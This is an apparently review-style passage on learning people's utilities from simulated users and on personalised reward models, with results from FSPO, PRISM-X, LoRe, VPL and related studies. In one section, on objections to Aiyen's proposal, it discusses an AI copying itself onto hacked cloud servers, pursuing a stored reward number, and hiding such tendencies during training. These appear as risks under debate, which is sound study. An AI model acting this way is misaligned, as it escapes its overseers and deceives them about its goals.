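The code that makes simulated users act contains a behaviour model, and some related methods make theirs explicit. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) start from a theory in which people perceive and move imprecisely, have prior beliefs and try to keep some cost low. They train a network to act as the theory predicts under many settings, then infer which settings best explain the recorded behaviour. In simulations, the results closely matched exact calculations where those were possible. The network makes the inference faster, but the theory determines what each action implies about the person's costs and beliefs.

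In *PABBO*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to pick which pair of options to show a user next. They draw artificial utility functions from sources such as a Gaussian process and simulate a user's choice from each pair. During training, they score the transformer by the highest true utility among the options shown so far, which they can compute because they know the function. With a new user, the transformer receives only the choices. It was several orders of magnitude faster than standard methods based on Gaussian processes, and often more accurate. The simulated users err as the probit model assumes, so a trained transformer will treat a real person's choices as if that person erred in the same way.

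In the Meta-World experiments, the behaviour model is the script that moves the arm. Each test trained and evaluated the predictor on the same kind of demonstration. If a predictor trained on mirrored users were applied to a user who reached straight for the goal, it would place the goal on the wrong side. The robot could not detect the mistake from the predictor's output, and a predictor that was more accurate on mirrored users would make the mistake more consistently.

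Rabinowitz and colleagues measured this effect with very simple agents that chose at random among five moves. In one population, nearly every agent made a single move almost all the time. In another, most agents spread their choices over all five. If an agent is seen moving left once, the correct probability that its next move is also left is 96% for the first population and 25% for the second. ToMnet learned approximately the right probabilities for the population it was trained on, and made worse predictions about agents from the other.

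When ToMnet was trained on both populations, it learned to infer from an agent's behaviour which population the agent came from. Training on a wide variety of simulated users should therefore make a utility predictor more robust, provided that the real user resembles some of them, which this result does not show.

Varying the simulated users can't help if users with different utilities behave identically. If half of the arms in training reach for the goal and half reach for its mirror image, the experimenter would have to record some other behaviour to tell the two groups apart, such as what each arm does after a robot brings the object to the wrong side.

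## Moving from simulated users to real people

A predictor trained on simulated users learns what a behaviour indicates about those users. Its estimates for real people will be right only if the same behaviour indicates the same thing about them.

Suppose a phone assistant sends a daily reminder, which half of the simulated users value at +1 and the other half at −1. The experimenter programs users who like it to leave it switched on with probability 0.8, and users who dislike it to leave it on with probability 0.2. Of the users who leave it on, 80% therefore like it, and the predictor learns to answer

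0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

Real people might be just as divided about the reminder but seldom open their settings. If each of them has a 50% chance of leaving it on, whether or not they like it, then the people who leave it on are evenly split between liking and disliking it, and the correct prediction is 0. More simulated data will only bring the predictor closer to 0.6. If the assistant could instead send a weekly summary that everybody values at 0.3, the summary would be the better choice, but the assistant would choose the reminder based on the prediction.

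The same error can occur even if real people behave exactly as the simulated users do. Suppose only 20% of real people like the reminder. Then 16% like it and leave it on (0.2 × 0.8), and another 16% dislike it but leave it on (0.8 × 0.2), so the right answer is again 0. The experimenter has to be right about both how people act on their utilities and how common those utilities are. Schwarzer and colleagues' guarantee for supervised training assumes both, since it requires the training users and the real users to come from the same distribution.

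In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), predictors trained on synthetic answers to questions ranked other synthetic answers almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.947, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When they ranked real answers from an online platform by how much users engaged with them, the correlation was −0.073. Predictors trained on the real answers transferred much better to synthetic ones, with a correlation of 0.759. Engagement isn't utility, but the result shows that a predictor can score almost perfectly in simulation and still be useless on real data.

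### The 2016 debate

In an online discussion in 2016, Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, debated whether an algorithm trained on artificial agents could infer people's utility functions. Kosoy proposed sampling utility functions at random, training an algorithm to infer each one from the behaviour of an agent pursuing it, and then applying the algorithm to a human.

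Christiano replied that a person would be far more complex than any agent the experimenter could sample. He added that the human case would also differ in kind, because a system should use what it knows about the world a person lives in to understand that person, and artificial agents would give it no practice at this. Kosoy answered that the experimenter could sample agents together with environments to which they had adapted.

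Christiano thought this required too much, since the experimenter would have to simulate a world as complex as the real one, containing an agent as sophisticated as a human. He expected powerful AI to arrive before anyone could do that, because a simulation with roughly human intelligence would itself be a powerful AI. The method would then come too late to align the first such systems.

Kosoy objected that the agents need not be as detailed as a human brain. Any system that understands people does so through a simplified model, and the training agents only have to be as complex as the people in that model. But Christiano argued that the system must be unable to tell the agents from humans, which is a much higher standard. In his example, a system can check that a person has solved a sudoku even if it can't solve sudoku the way people do, so it would notice if the simulated people never solved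 any. The same is true of every human skill that is easier to check than to perform, so the simulation would need most human abilities.

Kosoy answered that the simulation could generate the solution first, build the puzzle from it and give the solution to the simulated person, all out of the system's sight. Christiano agreed that some problems allow this but doubted that all do. For instance, large random logic problems built around a known solution look different from the rest. Kosoy then questioned whether a system could learn to model abilities that nobody can simulate. If it could generalise that far, it might also generalise from the utilities of simple agents to those of people. They didn't settle the matter, and Christiano suspected that they disagreed about whether anyone could generate training examples as complex as the real world.

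Language models have since changed part of this argument, because they can imitate people without anyone building a human mind by hand. But the imitations are often easy to detect. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model playing someone using a search system wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Given one real and one simulated message, a classifier rated the simulated one as more likely to be fake about 88% of the time. Better prompts made statistics such as message length more realistic, but when the classifier compared whole sessions, it still rated the simulated one as more likely to be fake at least 85% of the time. Changing the model's weights closed the remaining gap.

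*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses the standard that Christiano proposed as the training objective. The simulator is rewarded when its reply passes for that of a particular real user. Simulators trained this way were more human-like than those trained with other signals, and their replies matched the content of real ones about as well as those of a simulator rewarded for similarity alone. As part of the evaluation, 360 people read a user's history and guessed which of two replies that user had written.

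However, even a perfect imitation of real people would lack what makes simulated users valuable, which is that their utility is known. A simulator trained to copy real people's settings would leave the reminder on half the time, as they do, but nobody would know which of the simulated users liked it. If the experimenter sets the utility and writes the rule that turns it into behaviour, the utility is known but the behaviour may be unrealistic. Training on real behaviour can correct the unrealistic behaviour, but then it is again unclear what that behaviour reveals about utility.

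### Objections to Aiyen's proposal

The commenters who doubted Aiyen's 2022 proposal raised more specific versions of Christiano's worry. One example was a smoker who wants to quit. Someone replied that the assistant could treat the smoker as wanting to avoid both withdrawal and the harm from smoking. A powerful assistant could satisfy both wishes by suppressing the cravings and curing lung cancer, but the person who replied acknowledged that a weaker assistant with the same picture of the smoker might just keep them smoking. An assistant that can't satisfy both wishes has to know how much each one matters to the smoker, and it can't learn this from the smoking alone.

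One critic feared that designers would program the simulated characters badly and an AI would learn odd lessons from them that don't hold for people. Aiyen hoped that variety in the simulations would solve this, citing a robot hand that OpenAI trained in many simulations with different physical properties before using it in the real world. Aiyen also suggested adversarial training, in which another AI would look for users that the predictor gets wrong. The robot hand is an encouraging precedent, but its engineers knew which physical properties to vary, and nobody has a comparable list of the ways people's behaviour departs from what they value.

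The same critic pointed out that an AI in the real world will have options it never had in training, such as breaking into cloud servers and copying itself. Aiyen replied that an AI scored by the user's starting values has no reason to pursue such tricks, just as AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, doesn't draw smiley faces on the board. The critic answered that the score doesn't determine which goal the AI learns. Suppose the simulation stores the score in a particular memory location. An AI whose goal is to satisfy the user and one whose goal is a high number in that location will act identically until they can change the number directly.

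Aiyen granted that extrapolating beyond the training environment was risky. An AI inclined to hack the simulation might at least reveal this during training, although a deceptive one might not. The objection is most serious for an AI that acts. A predictor that only outputs numbers can't copy itself, but it can still badly misjudge outcomes unlike any in its training data, and another system may act on those numbers.

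Another commenter asked what would replace the score after deployment, when no utility function is available to check against. Aiyen suggested that the AI's learned model of human values could guide further learning. The commenter thought this was a terrible idea if the model was still imperfect, since nothing would correct it. For example, a predictor that gives the reminder a utility of 0.6 would keep treating that as correct.

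### FSPO

The closest practical trial, *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), used language models to simulate users. It generated more than a million synthetic preferences and used them to train a model to personalise its answers. During training, the model receives a few of a user's choices between pairs of answers and has to predict that user's choice in another pair. This is meant to teach it to infer what a new person likes from a few choices, without retraining.

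The researchers found that the data had to be diverse. A language model tends to give much the same answer each time it is asked how to learn to cook, so they had it first list viewpoints, such as watching videos, using a recipe book or taking a class, and then write an answer from each. They also combined several models. Average similarity between answers to the same question fell from 0.94 to 0.71, on a scale where identical answers score 1.

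The simulated users also had to be consistent. If a user's description doesn't mention diet, the model that labels their choices may prefer a vegan recipe in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. When a description was too vague to settle a choice, the researchers had a language model pick an answer and add a matching detail to the description. This reduced the labels' entropy, a measure of randomness, from 0.64 to 0.13. A coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 on this scale, and a choice that goes the same way 97% of the time has about 0.13. The researchers also discarded choices that changed when they swapped the order of the answers, and regenerated data if users disagreed with one another too much, since the model being trained can only transfer what it learns between users who have something in common.

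Some of these steps make the simulated users less like people. Real people are sometimes inconsistent, and the order in which they see two answers can affect their choice. Cleaner data probably makes it easier for a model to learn how choices relate to preferences, but it gives the model few examples of less tidy choices to learn from.

With synthetic users, personalised answers beat those of an unpersonalised model 87% of the time, averaged over three tasks. Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people, who labelled some pairs of answers and chose between personalised and other answers to 11 new questions. They preferred the personalised answers in 68% of comparisons with the original model and 72% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on varied answers.

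The drop from 87% to 70% is only a rough measure of how much performance fell with real people. The human study covered only general questions, on which the basic method won 83% of the time with synthetic users. A language model also judged the synthetic comparisons from the user's description, using the same procedure that had labelled the training data. On general questions with synthetic users, a model trained with IPO, a standard preference-tuning method that doesn't adapt to the individual, already beat the original model 72% of the time. The human study didn't include the IPO model, so it can't show how much of the success with real people came from knowing their individual choices.

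A win rate also doesn't measure how accurately the model recovered anyone's utility. An answer can win even if the model badly misjudged how much better it was for that person. The study could not have detected such an error because nobody knew the 50 participants' true utilities.

### Trials in 2026

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison between people and their simulated counterparts in *PRISM-X*. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI responses two years earlier. Each participant talked to four language models about several topics and ranked the models after each set of conversations. The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic details and what they had said about their values and what they wanted from AI.

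In aggregate, the simulated users' scores for the four models had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the real participants' scores, although a high correlation is easier to get with only four models. The simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals. The table compares them with the participants' own consistency, which is how well each person's ratings of the four models matched that person's ranking of them. The last column converts the study's rank correlations into the share of pairs in the same order.

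| Source of the predicted ranking | Same favourite as the participant | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 50% |
| Simulated user, after its own conversations | 32% | about 56% |
| Simulated user, after reading the participant's conversations | 40% | about 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 69% | about 79% |

Part of the problem was that simulated users favoured the model in the first position, a bias that real people hardly share. After holding their own conversations, simulated users ranked that model best 45% of the time and the one in the last position 7% of the time, compared with 24% and 29% for real participants. The simulated users also flattered the models more, avoided topics such as abortion and immigration, and resembled one another much more than real people do. Kirk and colleagues point out that they tested a simple method and that more advanced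 simulators exist. But a predictor trained on users like these would learn about a narrower population with different habits.

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a household assistant on simulated people and then tested it on 34 real ones. The participants preferred its personalised responses to an unpersonalised assistant's in 62% of comparisons. They hadn't yet given the assistant any feedback, so this doesn't show that it had learned what any of them wanted. In a later test, it adapted to participants' feedback over ten interactions, and they rated it higher on average than a version that didn't adapt. The researchers treated that result as descriptive because each group had only about 11 people.

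Xuan and colleagues also tested the assistant with different language models playing the user. The assistant judged correctly whether to interrupt in 88% of cases with GPT-4.1, which had helped to generate the training data. This fell to 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1. Because the score depends so much on the simulator, a high score with one simulator is weak evidence about how the assistant will do with people.

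Smaller trials have been more encouraging. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a method that asks a user a few questions before choosing a response. Its advantage with simulated users carried over to people, both when they played an assigned persona and when they followed their own tastes. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), agents trained on ratings from eight people did almost as well as agents trained on simulated ratings. But unlike the simulated raters, people often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour that the task's own reward scored about the same. The paper also cites a review of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

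These trials suggest that training on simulated users can produce something people like on average. The evidence that it recovers a particular person's utility is much weaker, and the *PRISM-X* results are a reason not to rely on simple simulators for that purpose.

### Narrowing the gap

One remedy is to vary the simulated users, but simulating more of them doesn't always add variety. Xuan and colleagues' assistant improved when they went from 10 training personas to 100, but not when they went to 1,000, possibly because the extra personas were too similar to the others. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and finds a large gap. Combining simulators that cover different parts of people's behaviour was a first step towards closing it.

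Variety alone doesn't determine the right answer. Suppose the experimenter in the reminder example adds an equal number of simulated users who leave the reminder on half the time, whether or not they like it. The prediction for somebody who leaves it on falls from 0.6 to 0.3, halfway to the right answer of 0. To get closer, the predictor needs other behaviour that distinguishes the two kinds of user, such as whether the person ever changes any settings.

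The predictor can also be fine-tuned on real people with assigned payoffs. For example, the researcher could pay some participants when the reminder is on and others when it is off. If both groups leave it on equally often, the predictor can learn that the setting reveals little about what people want. This corrects its assumptions about how people act, but not about how many of them like reminders, since the researcher chose the payoffs. To correct the latter, the researcher could survey people who leave the reminder on. If they answer honestly, the average of 100 answers would typically be within about 0.1 of the truth, easily close enough to tell 0 from 0.6.

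A system can also use a classifier like the one in *AutoSim* to check whether a person's behaviour resembles anything in its training data. If the classifier flags a record as unfamiliar, the system could ask the person a question instead of relying on its prediction. Some flags would be false alarms, because real people may write shorter messages than simulated users and still want the same things. A more serious problem is that real people may behave like simulated users for reasons that the simulation doesn't include. Half of the simulated users and half of the real people leave the reminder on, so a classifier given only this setting would flag nothing unusual, even though the predictor would output 0.6 instead of 0.

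## Predicting one person from a few comparisons

A predictor trained on real people's choices avoids the mismatch between simulated and real users, but most people make very few choices. PRISM is a dataset of conversations between 21 language models and about 1,500 people from 75 countries, some of whom Kirk and colleagues later brought back for *PRISM-X*. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learned each person's tastes from half of their PRISM conversations, which gave fewer than four comparisons per person on average. Datasets with more choices per person tend to have few people. According to *One Adapts to Any* (2026), only 40 people made at least 50 comparisons in a well-known collection of human judgements on summaries of Reddit posts, although those 40 made about 3,750 each.

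An ordinary reward model needs thousands of comparisons. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found in tests with simulated users that a separate model for each user needed about 25 times as many answers as a model that shared information between users.

### A shared set of rewards

Personalised reward models score a chatbot's responses as one particular user would. Most of them assume that people's tastes differ in only a few ways. Everyone shares a small set of base reward functions, φ₁ to φ_K, and each user u has a weight for each one. The user's utility for response y to prompt x is

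r_u(x, y) = w_u1 φ₁(x, y) + w_u2 φ₂(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y)

Suppose φ₁ measures how detailed a response is and φ₂ how friendly it is. Response A scores 2 for detail and 0 for friendliness, while response B scores 0 and 1. Maya's weights are 1 and 0.5, so her utilities are 2 for A and 0.5 for B, and Bradley–Terry predicts that she will pick A 82% of the time. Tom's weights are 0.2 and 1.4, so his utilities are 0.4 for A and 1.4 for B, and the model predicts that he will pick A 27% of the time.

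This is called a low-rank model. In a table of utilities with one row per user and one column per response, every row is a mixture of the same K rows. Recommender systems have long used the same idea to predict film ratings. Training fits the base functions and each user's weights to the recorded choices, so nobody has to choose the functions by hand.

For a new user, the researcher keeps the base functions fixed and estimates only the weights. Language models commonly represent a response as an embedding, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. A separate utility function for Maya would need 4,096 coefficients even if it were a simple weighted sum, but with eight base functions she needs only eight weights. But if no base function depends on whether an answer is in verse, the model can't represent a user who wants verse, however many comparisons that user makes.

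The weights alone also don't show what a person cares about. Training could equally well have produced one base function for detail plus friendliness and another for detail minus friendliness, and weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on these would give Maya exactly the same utilities as before. The comparisons can determine her utilities for responses (up to a constant), but not which set of base functions is right.

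### Opposite tastes

In LoRe, the system that Bose and colleagues built, a user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. This causes trouble when there are few base functions. Suppose the only one measures length, and that Maya likes long answers and Tom likes short ones. With one base function, everybody's weight has to be 1, so Maya and Tom get identical utilities. Dropping the rule that weights add up to 1 wouldn't help. The difference in utility between two responses is

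w × (φ(A) − φ(B))

and if w can't be negative, a longer response can never have a lower utility than a shorter one for anybody. If negative weights are allowed, Maya can have a weight of 1 and Tom a weight of −1. The alternative is to add a second base function that measures shortness, and give Tom a weight of 1 on that.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on simulated users who often had opposite tastes. With one base function, LoRe predicted 50.9% of held-out choices, about the same as guessing, while the paper's own method, which allows negative weights, predicted 89.0%. With two base functions, LoRe reached 88.8%.

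### What a new user's first answers change

LoRe fits a new user's weights by maximum likelihood. If Tom picks the friendlier of two responses, his weights shift towards the base functions that scored that response higher. LoRe refits the weights after each further comparison.

Variational preference learning, or VPL, does no fitting for a new user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use an encoder and a reward head, as Schwarzer and colleagues do. But this encoder reads a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a bell curve over possible descriptions z of that user, not a single description. The reward head uses z to score responses, and both parts train together to minimise

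loss = −log P(choices given z) + KL(q(z), p(z))

Here q(z) is the encoder's bell curve and p(z) is a fixed starting distribution. KL measures how far apart they are, so this term penalizes strong conclusions about a user unless they improve the encoder's predictions. The width of the bell curve shows how uncertain the description is, and the system can use it to choose the next question. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way gave the same performance with half as many answers.

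VPL's language tests used artificial users. In one test, half the users preferred the more helpful response and half preferred the more honest one. The researchers removed the pairs on which all the users agreed, so a single model for everyone could do no better than guessing. An ordinary reward model fitted to all the users predicted 49.8% of choices, and VPL predicted 74.8%.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) builds on an older idea from psychology, that each person has an ideal point and prefers whatever is closest to it. PAL learns a few prototype ideal points and makes each user's ideal a weighted average of them. If the prototypes are answers of 50 and 400 words, a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has an ideal length of 120 words, and prefers 150 words to 60 because 150 is closer. The real system measures distance in a space that it learns. A new user can start with the average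 ideal point of the training users, and their first comparisons then change only the weights. Chen and colleagues found that new users need to make more comparisons when there are more prototypes, because there are more weights to learn.

Shenfeld and colleagues' system, PReF, fits weights as LoRe does but allows them to be negative. Each question presents the pair of responses for which PReF's prediction could be furthest off, given the weights that are still plausible. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 chosen at random. The researchers compared three systems on simulated users who each had two traits, such as liking concise answers. The table shows how often a language model playing the user preferred the personalised response to an ordinary one.

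| System | After 5 answers | After 10 answers | After 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

VPL did as well as PReF after five answers but stopped improving after ten. Its encoder has to summarise any number of answers in a way it learned during training, whereas PReF solves for the weights again whenever it gets new answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines the two approaches by using an encoder to infer a new user's weights on shared base functions.

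PAL did well when its researchers built differences in taste into the data. They added colour filters to pairs of images and assigned two groups of users different preferred filters. PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model without personalisation. On the real Reddit judgements, it predicted 59.7% with five prototypes and 59.3% with one. Chen and colleagues attributed this small gain to the way the data were collected. The people who judged the summaries had followed a strict rubric, and the project that collected their judgements had kept only those who agreed well enough with its researchers.

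### The other-user control

A personalised model can beat a pretrained reward model without having learned anything about individuals. If most people in a dataset like shorter answers than the pretrained model rewards, any model trained on that dataset will make better predictions by learning this. A fairer comparison is with a population baseline, a single utility function fitted to everyone's choices.

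The population baseline isn't the average of people's utilities, though. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that fitting Bradley–Terry to a mixed population gives too little influence to people with strong preferences. Suppose 70% of users value a new feature at 1 and 30% value it at −10, where not having it is worth 0. The average utility is −2.3. But the 70% choose the feature 73% of the time and the others almost never do, so users choose it 51% of the time overall. The baseline therefore gives it a utility of about +0.05, which has the wrong sign.

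Eldagla and colleagues also used an other-user control. They predicted each user's held-out choices with the utility function fitted to that user, then with a function fitted to another user chosen at random. If both predict equally well, the user's own data added nothing, even if the predictions are accurate.

Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, makes the population baseline part of the model. It splits each user's weights into

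w_u = w̄ + δ_u

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is the user's departure from it. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a model of the population, and any accuracy lost by doing so is what the personal part contributed. The method penalises large values of both parts.

The researchers first tried the method on 60 simulated users who liked some qualities in a response and disliked others. All the users judged the same 1,200 responses. If each user had judged responses written specially for them, a single utility function could have scored well just by detecting which responses were tailored. At least two users made opposite choices on 37% of the pairs. These results come from one run.

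| Utility function used to predict a user's choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 48.0% |
| Fitted to everyone | 52.2% |
| Fitted to another user | 57.7% |
| Fitted to this user | 91.1% |
| The user's true utility | 100% |

Averaged over four runs, a user's own fitted function beat another user's by 40 percentage points. But for roughly half of the users, the fitted function was closer to someone else's true utility function than to their own. So a function can predict most of a person's choices among the available responses and still describe someone else better.

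### PRISM and Community Alignment

The 40-point advantage fell to about zero on two datasets of real choices, PRISM and Community Alignment. PRISM had 1,029 users. Community Alignment is a study of 15,000 people in five countries, and the test used 200 of its English-language users. Each had made at least 50 comparisons, with a median of 225.

On Community Alignment, Reward Basis Decomposition predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model. But setting every δ_u to zero raised accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, so the whole gain came from learning what this population liked. Results varied by about 0.2 points between runs, so even a one-point benefit from personal weights would have been detectable.

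The penalty on δ_u could have hidden a real effect by shrinking the personal weights towards zero. Eldagla and colleagues removed it and still found no benefit. They also found none among the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. LoRe mostly memorised its training data. It predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of new ones, which was worse than the pretrained model.

The researchers then tested adaptation to new people by fitting the model to 140 users, fixing the base functions and population weights, and learning δ_u for 60 others.

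| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy with population weights | Accuracy with personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

With five or ten comparisons, the personal weights mostly fitted chance patterns. When these users were new, a system would have predicted their choices better by ignoring their answers and treating each user as a typical member of the population.

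PRISM has far less data per person, so the researchers checked whether it had enough for the method to work. They took the real PRISM response pairs, removed any preference along one direction in the embedding, and planted a new one there, so that two groups of users preferred opposite ends. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy was 54% without a planted preference and 83% with one. A user's own utility function predicted 88% of choices, and one fitted to everyone predicted 57%.

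The planted preference was strong, at half the size of the typical total difference between two responses, and Eldagla and colleagues tried nothing weaker except zero. If the differences between responses were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, a typical difference along any one direction would be about 1/64 of the total, so the planted preference was about 32 times larger. The check shows that 15 comparisons are enough to detect two sharply opposed camps, but it provides little evidence about ordinary differences in taste.

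### The bug in earlier results

Bose and colleagues had reported much better results on PRISM, where LoRe predicted 71.0% of new users' choices from fewer than four comparisons each, while a single model for everyone predicted 61.0%. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's accuracy and found an error in the code that prepared the data. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so the rejected ones reached the language model with stray brackets and quotation marks, which a model could use to tell which response had been chosen.

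With this error, LoRe's accuracy on held-out choices was about 98%. After the researchers corrected it, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. They write that correspondence with LoRe's developers confirmed that the bug caused the higher published figures. Testing on held-out choices could not have exposed the bug, because the held-out pairs had the same brackets. An other-user control probably would have, since a model that relies only on brackets predicts everyone's choices equally well.

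### What the null result leaves open

Eldagla and colleagues limit their claim to what their method could recover from these data. The method could have missed real differences in several ways, so the result doesn't show that the people in PRISM and Community Alignment all want the same things.

All the experiments used embeddings from one pretrained reward model. That model was trained to judge what people generally like, so its embeddings may leave out features that matter only to some people. The method also assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. If Maya wants detail when she asks about medicine and brevity when she asks about films, a single set of weights may average the two preferences and predict neither well.

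Comparisons may reveal little about individuals. If one response is clearly better than the other, Maya and Tom will both pick it, however much their tastes differ elsewhere. In PRISM, people also discussed different things, so two people almost never judged the same pair. Shenfeld and colleagues considered PRISM unusable for their method for this reason, so they had language models play the participants and judge overlapping pairs instead. Their strong results on PRISM therefore come from simulated users.

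### Personalized RewardBench

One way to avoid uninformative pairs is to construct pairs in which the better response depends on what the person needs. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society. Each question came from a different person, with a list of what that person wanted the answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, wrote one response to cover these points and another to avoid them. A reward model passes if it scores the first response higher.

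Human annotators rated both responses from 1 to 5. The responses that covered the person's points averaged at least 4.8 for meeting that person's needs, and the others averaged below 1.5. Both kinds scored well for general quality, but their scores differed. On questions about society, for instance, helpfulness averaged 4.97 for the chosen responses and 4.30 for the rejected ones. A model could therefore get some pairs right without knowing anything about the person.

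The best accuracy in any of the three areas was 75.94%, which Gemini 3 Flash achieved on lifestyle questions when it saw only the question and the two responses, with no information about the person. Ma and colleagues explain that many personal needs overlap with common sense. For example, one person with a problem at work wanted advice on communicating with their supervisor. One response encouraged a structured conversation and the other discussed only technical matters, so a model could guess which was better. When Gemini 3 Flash also received the list of needs, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%, so most of the difficulty is in working out what the person wants.

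Ma and colleagues also trained personalised reward models on separate data, using two sizes of the Llama language model. They tested each with and without a profile describing the person. The table gives the average accuracy over the three areas.

| Reward model | Smaller Llama, no profile | Smaller Llama, profile | Larger Llama, no profile | Larger Llama, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
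| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

The best score came from the ordinary model built on the smaller Llama, without a profile. Profiles usually raised the scores of the models built on the larger Llama by a few points. But the benchmark can't test what VPL and PAL were designed to do, because it has only one question per person and no earlier comparisons. The researchers had to adapt both to read a written profile. For example, a network predicted PAL's weights from the person's recent posts. The low scores are therefore evidence about these adaptations more than about learning from comparisons.

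A benchmark is more useful if reward models that score well on it also lead to better responses. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses and to train a small language model. Another language model then checked the results against each person's list of needs. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and these results was 0.26 for picking responses and 0.37 for training. For two earlier personalised benchmarks, it was 0.14 or below. But with only six models, a random ordering would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both practical tests.

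### Do the two studies conflict?

In Personalized RewardBench, knowing what a person wants raises accuracy by more than 20 points, while Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights gave no improvement. These results are compatible because the personal information is different. The list of needs in Personalized RewardBench states what the person wants from the answer to the current question. Personal weights have to be inferred from choices about other questions, and they can help only if the same tastes apply to the new one. For example, a person's choice between two travel itineraries may reveal nothing about what they want from advice about a supervisor.

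Other records may be as informative as comparisons. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a model that ranks responses using a profile of the user's content, without any comparisons, matched VPL on three datasets. One can also give a general language model the person's history, but this doesn't always help. Ma and colleagues found that adding raw histories to a reward model's input lowered its accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above its original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely needs.

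### Evidence from real users

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who chose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one response was GPT-4o's usual answer and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The base functions came from simulated users, so training on simulated users also carried over to people in this test.

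The Reddit judgements also provide some support. Bose and colleagues trained on 20 people and adapted to 20 others, using 50 comparisons from each new person. With 100 comparisons from each training user, LoRe correctly predicted 66.2% of the new people's choices, compared with 60.0% for a single model for everyone. With 150, the figures were 66.7% and 64.3%, so the extra data reduced LoRe's advantage from 6.2 to 2.4 percentage points. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun this test, and it isn't clear whether the bug affected it.

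Neither study included an other-user control, nor did the 50-person trial of FSPO. If most of the volunteers found GPT-4o's usual answers too long, for example, weights learned from any one of them would have produced shorter answers that the others also preferred. PReF would then have won 67% of comparisons by correcting a common complaint. Showing each volunteer some responses adapted to a different volunteer would reveal how much of the preference was personal.

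## Using a pretrained language model as the predictor

People who have made only a few paired comparisons may still have left years of emails, purchases and browsing, which a language model can take in as text. To turn such a record into utilities without training anything, a researcher would:

1. Put the record in the prompt, such as Maya's purchases, an interview with her or her answers to a survey.
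2. Describe two outcomes and ask the model which one Maya would choose.
3. Ask many times, swapping the order of the outcomes in half of the runs, since language models often favour one position.
4. Repeat this for other pairs, and fit Bradley–Terry utilities to all the answers.

Suppose the model predicts that Maya would choose a hike over a museum in 73% of runs, the museum over the beach in 73%, and the hike over the beach in 80%. The best-fitting utilities are about 0.8 for the hike, 0 for the museum and −0.8 for the beach, which give 69%, 69% and 84% for the same comparisons. No utilities reproduce the model's answers exactly, but a much larger mismatch would suggest that the answers don't come from a single utility function.

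The size of the fitted utilities depends on the language model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are and works like 1/β in Boltzmann rationality. If the model's internal scores for two one-word answers differ by 1, it gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the fitted difference in utility, although nothing about Maya has changed. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the same answer and the fitted difference is infinite.

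The randomness in the model's choices could also reflect either variation in Maya's behaviour or uncertainty about her preference. She might choose the hike on 73% of weekends, in which case a difference of 1 is right. Or she might have a firm preference that can't be determined from her record. If there is a 73% chance that she values the hike 5 more than the museum and a 27% chance that she values it 5 less, the expected difference is 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or 2.3. The model could pick the hike in 73% of runs in both cases, so the fitted difference would be 1 either way.

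### What pretraining supplies and hides

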